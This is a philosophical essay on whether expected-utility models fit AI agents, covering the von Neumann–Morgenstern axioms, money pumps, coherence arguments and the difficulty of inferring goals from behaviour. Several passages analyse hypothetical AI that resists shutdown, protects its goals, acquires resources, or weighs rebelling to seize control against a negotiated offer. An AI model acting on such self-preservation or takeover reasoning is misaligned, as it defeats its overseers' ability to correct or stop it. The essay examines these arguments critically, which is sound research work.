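# Expected-utility models of AI agents and what they assume about preferences, the self and agency

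## The expected-utility model and its use for AI agents

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty in economics, statistics and philosophy. An agent that follows it gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, for how much the agent wants that outcome. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. AI safety researchers use this theory to reason about machines that nobody has built yet. Their expected-utility model represents a future system as an agent that chooses in this way, and they use it to work out what such an agent would do about its off switch or the world's resources.

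Expected-utility theory grew out of the study of gambling. In letters of 1654, Pascal and Fermat valued a bet by its average winnings in money. *Decision Theory*, by Thoma, describes a game that raises a problem for this rule. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, for a prize that starts at $2 and doubles with each tail. The average winnings are $2 · 1/2 + $4 · 1/4 + $8 · 1/8 and so on. Each term adds $1, so the total is infinite, yet most people would pay only a small sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed averaging what the money is worth to the player, an early form of utility, instead of the money itself.

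### The formula, the axioms and the theorem

In modern notation the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(o(a, s)),

where *s* runs over the possible states of the world, p(s) is the probability of each state, and o(a, s) is the outcome of doing *a* in that state. Thoma's example is someone wondering whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. Her boat may or may not be seaworthy, and she thinks the chances are even.

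| | Seaworthy (50%) | Not seaworthy (50%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay in home town | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The boat has the higher expected utility, 0.5 · 200 + 0.5 · 20 = 110. If the chance of a seaworthy boat fell below 4/9, about 44%, she should stay at home.

The obvious worry is where numbers like 200 and 20 come from. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to extract them from the agent's preferences. Their agent compares lotteries, a lottery being a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B when it likes A more, and A ∼ B when it is indifferent. Write pA + (1−p)B for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern need four axioms:

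- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p for which pA + (1−p)C ∼ B. However good or bad an outcome is, other prizes can outweigh a small enough chance of it.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing two lotteries in the same way with a third leaves the preference between them as it was.

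None of these axioms is obviously true. Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) doubts that an agent must be able to do this. Continuity seems wrong to people who say they would never risk death for $10, but they would probably cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

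The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). Results like this are called representation theorems. They show that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility.

The encyclopedia's traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can work out her utility for Bangkok by offering her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and varying the odds. She takes the lottery when it gives a 95% chance of Cardiff, but keeps Bangkok when the chance is 20%. If she is indifferent at exactly 70%, and we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) must equal the expected utility of that lottery, which is 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 = 0.7.

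The proof of the theorem extends this method to everything the agent might face. Continuity guarantees that each outcome has such a point of indifference between the best outcome and the worst. By independence, the agent can replace Bangkok in any larger lottery with a 70% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam without making the lottery better or worse. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam therefore becomes a 35% chance of Cardiff and a 65% chance of Amsterdam, and its utility is 0.35. After enough replacements, every lottery reduces to some chance of the best outcome and the remaining chance of the worst. Completeness and transitivity put all lotteries in one order, in which a higher chance of the best outcome always ranks higher.

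The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have come out at 3.8, and the traveller would make all the same choices. The theorem fixes u only up to scale and zero point, so if u works, a·u + b also works for any positive a and any b. "Twice as much utility" therefore has no meaning in the model. Ratios of differences are meaningful because they stay the same when the scale changes. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is 7/3 the size of the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on either scale. The numbers also can't be used to compare agents. Two travellers with identical preferences get identical utilities, even if one longs to visit Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

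The theorem supplies an as-if representation, a description that fits the traveller's choices without specifying what produces them. She doesn't need to calculate anything or have a quantity in her head that corresponds to u.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed how to derive both a probability for each state of the world and a utility for each outcome from the agent's preferences over acts, which he treats as assignments of outcomes to states. This requires a very large set of acts, including, as Thoma points out, one that brings the agent great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. A decade later, Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that doesn't need such acts. He treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, and weights each outcome by the probability of the state *given* the act. This matters when acting changes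 the probabilities, for example if deciding to live on her boat makes someone more likely to have a seaworthy one. However, Jeffrey's theorem determines the probabilities and utilities less precisely than Savage's does.

### A money pump

The best-known argument that preferences should obey the axioms is that violating them can be expensive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from advanced AI, gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay for the mathematical explanation site Arbital. A diner holding a slice of mushroom pizza prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion.

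1. A trader offers him pineapple for the mushroom slice plus one cent. He prefers pineapple, so he pays.
2. The trader offers onion for the pineapple, free of charge. He accepts.
3. The trader offers mushroom for the onion, again for nothing. He accepts.

He now has the slice he started with and one cent less. Refusing every trade would have left him better off by his own standards, and if his tastes don't change, the trader can repeat the trades. A money pump is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with something it likes less than what it could have kept.

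The argument rules out the cycle but doesn't favor any particular taste, since any of the six strict orderings of the three toppings would have saved the cent. It also assumes that the diner acts on his preferences whenever a trade comes up, likes pineapple enough to pay a cent for it, and judges each offer by itself without looking ahead to where the series leads. Defenders and critics of money pumps argue mostly about that last assumption.

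### Description, norm and forecast

People use the model in at least three ways, and evidence that bears on one may be irrelevant to another. Economists use it to describe what people do, for example to help explain the demand for insurance. When psychologists find people whose choices violate the axioms, that is evidence against the model as a description.

Many philosophers use the model as a standard of rational choice. On this use, a finding that people's choices depart from the model is evidence that they choose irrationally, rather than evidence against the model. Thoma also distinguishes this use from using the theory to guide deliberation. Expected utility could be the right standard for judging a choice even if most people would choose better by following simple rules of thumb.

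AI safety researchers mainly want to predict how systems that do not yet exist will behave. A proof that a rational agent would satisfy the axioms does not establish that a trained neural network will. Humans violate the axioms in many ways, but machines may not. Omohundro accepts that the theory describes people badly but still expects it to describe advanced AI well. To move from a standard of rationality to a prediction, he needs a reason to think that future systems would come to resemble the theory's rational agent.

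### The coherence argument

The reason given for modelling AI agents this way is that any other kind of agent would lose out. Omohundro (2007), a computer scientist whose company was working on self-improving software, gave an early version of this argument in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*. The classical theorems start from axioms that a rational agent is supposed to accept, but he noticed that a machine with a complicated history has no obvious reason to accept them. He started instead from "vulnerabilities", which he defines as anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. His example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives in circles, wasting fuel and time. He claims that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

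Yudkowsky's version relies on dominated strategies, those for which some alternative does strictly better. In one example, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget cares only about the number of lives he saves. If he pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved more people for less money. Leaving aside options too big for the budget, if his choices don't fit some consistent price per life, a different use of the same money would save more lives. He need not have a price in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 a life and refuses every option above $600,000, and there are none in between, any price in that range describes his choices equally well. Arbital presents this as one of a large family of results that support the same conclusion.

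With its steps spelled out, the coherence argument has three premises:

1. Exploitability: for each axiom there is an argument that an agent which violates it can be led into a sure loss.
2. Avoidance: advanced AI systems will not be open to such losses.
3. Informativeness: knowing that a system acts as if it maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

Exploitability needs a separate argument because, as *There are no coherence theorems* stresses, the representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage and of Jeffrey do not involve dominated strategies or exploitation. They connect axioms to a formula. Money pumps have to supply the link from axioms to losses, one axiom at a time, and the pizza trades deal only with cycles. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* similarly complained that Yudkowsky argues for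 transitivity and independence while the theorem needs four axioms. Omohundro defends completeness differently. In a talk of November 2007, he grants that the theorem requires all outcomes to be comparable, but argues that a system may have to choose between any two of them: "It has to make a choice!" Critics reply that a forced choice need not express a preference, and they also doubt that any money pump supports continuity.

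Omohundro argues that AI systems will avoid exploitable weaknesses because they can improve themselves. Evolution, he observes, repairs only the weaknesses that an animal's surroundings expose. He remembers a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month, because its ancestors had never encountered bumpers. A system able to inspect and rewrite its own code could look for vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them. It would have a reason to remove them, but Omohundro acknowledges in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that this holds only where the repair does not take too many resources. The premise can also be supported without self-improvement, since developers and customers keep the systems that perform well, and a system that habitually wastes resources performs poorly.

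The main dispute over avoidance is how much the proviso about effort matters, since a vulnerability that no one will ever find may not be worth fixing. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He answers that a machine far more capable than people may act incoherently only in ways that people cannot detect, so it will still look coherent to them.

Exploitability and avoidance, together with the theorem, imply that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility. This conclusion is not enough to predict what such an AI will do, because the axioms do not specify its utility function. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) predicts that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will tend to protect their utility functions, defend themselves and acquire resources unless something in their design counteracts these tendencies. His standard illustration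 is a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it wins. It will resist being switched off because it would then win no games. But a machine whose utility function ranks being switched off above everything else would satisfy the axioms equally well, and it would try to be switched off. Some critics go further and hold that, if outcomes can be described as finely as one likes, every possible behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function, in which case no prediction follows from the conclusion alone.

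### Idealisation and the test for a substantive commitment

A defender of the model can admit that no real system will fit it exactly. Models in every science contain idealisations, which are deliberate simplifications or falsehoods that make the model usable. An expected-utility maximiser with unlimited computing power and a sharp probability for every event is one such idealisation. The objection that no such machine could exist is therefore weak unless the critic also shows that the idealisation affects the result.

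Decision theorists already face a small version of this problem. The boat table leaves out whether the sailor will have enough money for the year, which she cares about, and Thoma calls the table hopelessly underspecified. Savage distinguished such "small world" problems from the "grand world" problem, which would include everything relevant to the choice and nobody could write down. According to the philosopher James Joyce, an agent may rationally rely on the small table to the extent that she has good reason to think a full table would give the same answer.

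We can hold models of AI agents to much the same standard. For a given conclusion, we can identify which claims about the system must be true for it to follow, then relax them one at a time and check whether it still does. A claim is a substantive commitment if it could be false and the conclusion depends on it. An assumption that can be dropped without affecting the conclusion is a harmless idealisation in that argument, though a different argument may depend on it.

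Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* applies the expected-utility model to a hypothetical AI system whose goals conflict with those of its makers. Forethought is a research group concerned with the arrival of advanced AI. If the system rebels, it has a 50% chance of seizing control of the universe's resources, and it gets nothing if it fails. Its utility rises linearly with the resources it controls, so rebellion is worth as much to it as having half the universe's resources for certain. People would have to offer it more than half to secure its cooperation.

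The assumed 50% chance of success can be changed without affecting the rest of the reasoning. At 10%, the threshold drops to a tenth. The assumption that utility rises in a straight line with resources matters more. If utility rose with the square root of resources, a quarter of the universe would be worth half as much as the whole, and any offer above a quarter would be enough. The claim that people must offer more than half therefore depends on the straight line. The weaker claim, that some offer short of everything would be enough, still holds without it, provided the system trusts people to hand over what they promise, which Forethought doubts it would for so large an amount. Both claims also depend on completeness, because they assume a single point at which the system switches from rebelling to cooperating. A system with no preference either way between rebellion and a whole range of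 offers has no such point, however accurately anyone estimates its chances.

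## What the model counts as a preference

The axioms restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, but they don't specify what it takes to have a preference. Suppose a developer repeatedly offers a language model a choice between fixing a program and summarising a report, and the model chooses to fix the program nine times in ten. Economists and philosophers disagree about what must be true for the model to prefer fixing programs, and a safety argument that works under one of their accounts can fail under another.

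### Four readings of "prefers"

According to the theory of revealed preference, long popular among economists, preferring A to B means choosing A, or being disposed to choose it, when both are on offer. An AI system needs very little to have preferences in this sense. The language model has them if its choices are stable enough, and so does a chess program with respect to its moves. The developer still has to check which feature of the options the model is responding to. If it always takes the first job in the list, its choices reveal no preference between programs, only a disposition to pick the first position. Omohundro's defence of completeness, that a system has to choose, works if preferences are understood as choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, preferences are then automatically complete, which leaves no room for the preferential gaps discussed in a later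 section.

The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that choices can give a false picture of preferences. Two prisoners might each most like to go free at the other's expense, yet both keep silent because they accept a code against betraying a partner. An observer who infers their preferences from their choices will wrongly conclude that each likes shared silence best. An observer could misread the language model's picks in the same way, since it may take the program only because it was instructed to take the harder job.

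Sen's objection makes sense only if a preference is something other than the choice. One candidate is a mental state that causes the choice. Franz Dietrich and Christian List defended this view in 2016 as "mentalism", against the "behaviourism" that treats talk of preferences as shorthand for behaviour. They argue that behaviour can be the main evidence for preferences without being the same thing, and that economists can infer preferences from it much as physicists infer particles they cannot see. The language model would have a preference of this kind only if it had an internal state that ranked the two jobs, lasted from one choice to the next and caused its choices. Researchers could test for such a state by altering it and checking whether the choices change to match.

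According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgement that one option is better or more desirable than another. The judgement normally explains the choice, but someone can judge that it would be better to stay at home and go out anyway. On this view, a language model would need to make such a judgement about the jobs to prefer one of them, and an internal push towards one would not be enough. Its statement that it would rather fix the program is weak evidence of a judgement, because a model trained on human writing could produce that sentence without making one.

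Finally, a preference may be part of a pattern that an interpreter finds in behaviour. Thoma traces this use of decision theory to Frank Ramsey, Donald Davidson and David Lewis. Davidson called working out an agent's beliefs and desires from its actions "radical interpretation", and he thought it possible only if the interpreter assumes the agent is somewhat rational. Suppose the language model opens the program file because it has mistaken it for the report. Under revealed preference, this counts as choosing the program. Because an interpreter ascribes beliefs and preferences together, they can say that the model wanted the report and made an error. The system's pattern of behaviour must be rich enough for such ascriptions to make good sense of it, but no single part inside the system has to correspond to the preference.

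The best reading may depend on how the theory is used. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2016), the philosopher Samir Okasha argued that the theory requires psychologically real beliefs and utilities when it is used to describe agents, but requires the behaviourist reading when it is used as a standard of rational choice. Forecasts about AI systems are descriptions, so on Okasha's view they require beliefs and utilities that are real inside the system. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not show that a system has these.

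### Why the theorem does not put utilities inside the agent

The theorem guarantees that a utility function fits the preferences of any agent that obeys the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compare this to representing a cash machine as a human bank teller who never tires, even though there is no teller inside the machine.

Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who obeys the axioms and wants to keep Irene Adler safe. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, in the sense of his dispositions to act, unchanged. He now wants to put Adler in danger, but he goes on protecting her. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer describe his beliefs and desires. Someone who objects that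 no real mind could have dispositions so at odds with its beliefs and desires is relying on a law of psychology to connect utilities with desires, and that law needs evidence.

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, makes a similar point about the probabilities. Take an agent whose strength of belief in a proposition is not p but

b = 9p + 1,

so that it runs from 1 for what she thinks impossible to 10 for what she is sure of. These numbers break the laws of probability. A sailor who thinks the chances are even that her boat is seaworthy has a belief of 5.5 that it is and 5.5 that it isn't. These add up to 11, although she can be no surer than 10 of anything. If she multiplied these beliefs by utilities and added up the results, she would sometimes choose differently from an expected-utility maximiser. But suppose she then subtracts the plain sum of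 the utilities:

V(a) = Σ b(s) · u(o(a, s)) − Σ u(o(a, s)) = 9 · EU(a).

With the utilities from the boat table, living on the boat scores 5.5 · 200 + 5.5 · 20 − 220 = 990, and staying at home scores 5.5 · 100 + 5.5 · 100 − 200 = 900. V is always nine times the expected utility, which was 110 for the boat and 100 for home, so it ranks every set of options in the same order. The subtraction makes a difference when the chance of a seaworthy boat is near 4/9, the threshold at which she should change her mind. At 44%, just under the threshold, the sum without the subtraction is higher for the boat (1,112.8 against 1,100), while V and expected utility are both higher for staying at home.

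Nobody could tell from the sailor's choices which of the two procedures she follows. She satisfies the axioms either way, so satisfying them does not show that her beliefs are probabilities or that she maximises expected utility.

One could reply that b and p are two scales for the same state of mind, like Fahrenheit and Celsius for temperature. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott asks whether such alternatives are different psychological theories or the same theory in different notation. Anyone who thinks that utilities and degrees of belief are real needs an answer, because without one it is unclear what it means to say that an agent has probabilistic beliefs. The two descriptions are different theories if some process inside the sailor carries out the subtraction, but if nothing inside her corresponds to one calculation rather than the other, it is hard to see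 how they differ except in notation.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that getting from the theorem to an agent's actual desires requires a further assumption, which must be either an empirical claim or a definition. If it is an empirical claim, it predicts people's choices poorly. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, and psychologists have theories that predict such choices better than expected utility does. If it is a definition, it cannot be false, but "utility" then means whatever is left of an agent's preferences after taking out its beliefs, including every impulse and bad habit. The claim that the agent maximises its utility then becomes trivial.

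A more cautious claim is that *if* an agent satisfied the axioms, the theorem's utilities would describe what it wants. People don't satisfy the axioms, so no experiment on them contradicts this claim, but Meacham and Weisberg reply that no experiment supports it either. An agent could come to satisfy the axioms in many ways, some of them without numerical desires, and nobody has observed such agents. Likewise, even if the coherence argument establishes that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms, it doesn't show which of the many possible mechanisms will be responsible.

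### Separating a system's goals from its planning

The theorem assumes that the agent is trying to get *more* of whatever u measures. Without this assumption, behaviour reveals even less about goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what an AI system could learn about people's goals by watching them. Their formal setup has three parts:

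- A policy π gives the action that the agent takes in each state.
- A reward function R gives each action in each state a score from −1 to 1. It represents what the agent wants.
- A planner p turns a reward function into a policy. It represents how the agent pursues what it wants, including all its biases and mistakes.

A planner p and a reward function R fit an agent with policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns the reward function into that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy and the environment perfectly, so further observation could not help. The observer still learns nothing about R, because for every reward function there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy.

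For example, suppose a delivery robot has three actions available, with these scores:

| Action | R | −R |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 1 | −1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Crush the parcel | −1 | 1 |

A robot that maximises R delivers the parcel. A robot that minimises −R also delivers it, because −1 is the lowest score in the last column. The two robots behave alike whatever the scores are. But crushing parcels would best satisfy the second robot's goal, and its planner always picks the action that satisfies that goal least. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) both fit π.

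Occam's razor, the principle that a simple explanation is likelier to be true than a complicated one, is not enough to dismiss the perverse robot. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair (p, R). Changing (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Some silly explanations are also about as simple as any explanation can be. One gives the agent a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for everything else, so every agent counts as flawless.

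A sensible account of a human being is probably much longer. It has to include the exact size of each bias. For example, it has to specify how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what they will pay for chocolate, and explain why it changes what they will pay for wine by less. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly explanations are close to the shortest possible, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the sensible ones are longer, and support this with informal arguments.

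People nevertheless routinely ascribe goals to each other and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what it is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. These assumptions do not come from observation. Davidson's requirement that an interpreter treat the agent as partly rational is one example. We have some reason to trust such assumptions about other people because we are people ourselves, but they may be much less reliable for a system with a different origin.

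The result concerns only behaviour, but developers can also examine and change an AI system's internals. If the delivery robot stores its scores in one place and searches through them with a separate routine, an engineer could replace that routine with one that maximises the score. The robot with R would then behave as before, while the robot with −R would start crushing parcels. The two explanations therefore lead to different predictions about a system that someone repairs, or that repairs itself as Omohundro expects. In a neural network whose goals and planning are not separate parts, this replacement may be impossible, and there is perhaps no fact about which explanation is right.

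Some researchers hope to read goals from a network's internal states. According to The Decoder, the philosopher David Chalmers calls this "propositional interpretability" and argues that it increasingly makes sense to explain AI systems in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching internal features to these categories are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour. An internal feature counts as a desire partly because of what it leads the system to do, so examining internal states cannot replace observing behaviour. It can, however, rule out some explanations that fit the behaviour.

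### When an as-if description is enough

A defender of the expected-utility model can argue that if a utility function predicts what a system will do, nobody needs to find it inside the system. The defender can cite Dekel and Lipman (2010), two economists who hold that the purpose of a descriptive theory of choice is to provide predictions and understanding.

This is right for some predictions. The traveller whose utilities are 1 for Cardiff, 0.7 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam may never have faced a choice between an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam and an 80% chance of Bangkok with a 20% chance of Amsterdam. The expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.56, so we predict that she takes the Bangkok lottery. We would predict the same using Zynda's alternative or by describing her as minimising −u. We are interpolating, because these lotteries recombine prizes whose place in her ranking we already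 know. We assume only that she satisfies the axioms over those prizes and that whatever produces her choices has stayed the same. Developers could predict many of a language model's ordinary choices in this way, such as which of two jobs it will pick when both are much like jobs it has had before.

Suppose a trip to Dublin is added to her options. She has never been offered one in any form, so her past choices are compatible with any utility for it. To predict what she will do, we would have to know *why* she likes Cardiff, and her utilities don't record that.

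Predictions about dangerous AI usually concern situations the system has not yet faced. Suppose Omohundro's chess machine has never had a chance to interfere with its off switch. It might contain a lasting representation of games won, which it consults whenever it plans anything, or it might contain an enormous collection of learned responses to chess positions. Both machines could have played the same moves in every game so far, and "it maximises the number of games it wins" would describe both equally well. Only the machine that plans everything around winning gives us a reason to expect it to resist being switched off, as Omohundro predicts, and only if it also understands what the switch does. His prediction that such systems will protect their utility functions depends even more on their internal workings, because a system must contain a utility function in order to protect it.

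A defender could rightly say that preferences include dispositions that nothing has yet triggered. If the machine is disposed to interfere with its switch when it can, then it already prefers to stay on, and a utility function that covers all its dispositions will include that preference. But such a function is useless for the forecast, because one would have to know how the machine would treat its switch before writing the function down.

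The lasting cause might also lie outside the system. If developers keep discarding chess machines that lose, the remaining machines will go on playing as if they wanted to win, whatever mechanism they contain. We can use this to predict future games, because developers will still be discarding the losing machines. But we can't predict that the machines will protect their off switches unless something in training or in the market also favours machines that do.

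### Preferences as patterns in language models

Interpretationism is a better defence of the as-if description. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour well, and those desires are real rather than convenient fictions. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1981 that anything predictable in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Interpretationists still agree with the as-if reading that no separate part of the system has to match each desire.

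*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this and rival theories to language agents, programs that connect a language model to a written memory and a procedure for making plans. One of the agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 started with a description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It then behaved in complex ways that would tend to make the party succeed, given what it observed of its simulated world. Interpretationists and people who think that desires are dispositions can both say that the agent wanted to hold the party. Even a philosopher who insists on internal representations can point to the sentences in the agent's memory and to the special process by which it considers its goals when deciding what to attend to.

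A language model without such a memory is a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider models that invent a name and use it to refer to something new. This is hard to explain if a model only passes on the meanings of its training text, as a photocopier does, but easy to explain if the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. They point out that interpretationists can accept the explanation in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and that very simple creatures, without consciousness or great intelligence, could have attitudes in the same sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, disagree, denying that language models can plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT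 Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of internal representation, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models also have stable dispositions to act.

Interpretationists have an answer to the problem of new situations. If "it wants to hold a party" has correctly predicted an agent's behavior in many different circumstances, including some that its designers never planned for, this is evidence that it will predict correctly in the next one. People predict each other in this way without looking inside anyone's head. But the strength of the evidence depends on the range of circumstances in which the predictions have succeeded. Correctly predicting how an agent sends invitations is little evidence of what it would do with access to its own off switch. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to interpreters, who need a reason to prefer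 the ordinary interpretation to the perverse one that fits equally well.

The choice between interpretationism and realism about internal states also affects what the coherence argument has to prove. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, observes that interpretationist accounts, which ground goals in patterns of behaviour, already require some coherence because without it there is no pattern to find, while realist accounts, which ground goals in internal representations, don't require it. A person at a buffet may want both to eat a great deal and to keep her friends' good opinion, and these desires are real even if she trades them off differently from one minute to the next. Shea therefore thinks that a realist should add mechanisms for coherence to the account of what an agent is, and that these become more necessary as a system's ways of pursuing goals become more complex.

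If a language model's choices conflict badly, an interpretationist will doubt that it has preferences about those matters at all, while a realist can say that it has several strong preferences and nothing that reconciles them. So for the interpretationist, the claim that AI systems with preferences will have fairly coherent ones is close to true by definition, though whether a given system has preferences must still be found out. For the realist, the claim is a prediction that could be wrong. A system whose preferences conflict might still pursue each of its goals effectively for long enough to do harm.

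## How outcomes are described

A series of trades is a mistake only if the agent could have had the same thing for less. The pizza diner looks exploited because we assume that a mushroom slice after three trades is the same outcome as a mushroom slice before them. The axioms don't specify when two outcomes are the same. Anyone who applies the model has to decide that first, and if they distinguish outcomes finely enough, the model fits every possible agent.

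### Paying to get an apple back

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that starts with an apple. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and another to swap the carrot for an apple. If the possible outcomes are just "apple", "banana" and "carrot", a utility function would have to satisfy

u(banana) > u(apple), u(carrot) > u(banana) and u(apple) > u(carrot).

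No numbers do, so the agent violates transitivity, and it has lost three pence.

Bales then puts a date on each outcome. The agent prefers a banana at time 1 to an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 to a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 to a carrot at time 3. These are six different outcomes and none of them appears twice, so there is no cycle. Utilities like these would produce the trades:

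| | Apple | Banana | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Time 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Time 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent adds up its utilities over the three times and counts each penny as a loss of 0.01. Making every trade gives it 3 − 0.03 = 2.97, while keeping the apple throughout gives it 1. By trading, the agent maximises its utility and spends its three pence on things it wants.

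Redescribing outcomes is sometimes the right way to understand a circular series of purchases. Someone who buys a return ticket ends up where she started with less money, but she doesn't worry that the airline has money-pumped her, because she wanted the trip (Grace 2021, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*). Redescribing outcomes can also make the Allais choices, a well-known apparent violation of independence that a later section explains, consistent with independence.

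### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this flexibility against the coherence argument. His example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let π be the robot's policy and let *h* be a complete history, meaning every state the world passes through and every action the robot takes. Define

u(h) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one π would take, and 0 otherwise.

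Following π gives the robot an expected utility of 1 whatever happens in the world, and no policy can do better. The same formula works for any other policy.

The function has to score the history as a whole. Suppose instead that it gave the robot 1 for each action that matches π, and that the robot's battery lasts ten steps. Twitching until the battery dies would score 10. If plugging itself in took one step and let it twitch for 99 more, that would score 99, so a maximiser of this function would plug itself in, which the real robot never does. When the function scores whole histories, a single departure from π brings the total to 0, so a maximiser would keep twitching, as the robot does.

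The twitching robot is therefore an expected-utility maximiser that lacks the tendencies Omohundro predicted. A machine that maximised its number of twitches might defend its power supply, but this robot lets its battery run down. Bales concludes that informativeness, the third premise of the coherence argument, is "false in the most extreme way possible". If every behaviour maximises some utility function, knowing that an AI system will maximise one doesn't help us predict what it will do.

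He adds that fixing the utilities would not be enough if the probabilities remained free. We could assume that a chess program wants only to win and still explain every blunder by saying that it believed the move would win.

Shah also asks what the theorem could contribute in a world without chance, where a system can foresee the result of every action. The continuity and independence axioms concern lotteries, so they would not restrict the system's choices there. It would need only a consistent ranking of outcomes. A superintelligent system seems no less dangerous in such a world, but it is hard to see how it could be dangerous just because its ranking contains no cycles. The danger must come from what the system ranks highly. Shah thinks people probably will build systems with goals because of what developers want and how they train systems, but he denies that the theorem supports this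 prediction.

### Broome's challenge to the Humean

Philosophers had this problem before AI safety researchers did. David Hume held that reason can tell people how to get what they want but can't criticise what they want. A moderate Humean adds that a person's preferences must be coherent. In *Can a Humean be Moderate?*, Broome (1993) argued that this position is unstable.

His example is a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains.

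Broome thinks we need what he calls rational requirements of indifference to decide whether Maurice is incoherent. These forbid preferring one outcome to another when the difference between them gives no reason to. If cowardice is a reason to care how one came to stay at home, the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes, and Maurice's preferences contain no cycle. If it isn't, he is required to be indifferent between them, and his preferences are incoherent. But a requirement of indifference is a judgement about what it is reasonable to want, and Humeans think such judgements can't be based on reason. Without these requirements, anyone can split outcomes as Maurice does, so the demand for coherence doesn't rule out any preferences.

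The difficulty affects any purely instrumental theory, meaning one that takes ends as given and covers only how to pursue them. We have to know which differences the agent cares about before we can list the outcomes, but we need the agent's preferences over a list of outcomes to apply the representation theorem and work out what it cares about.

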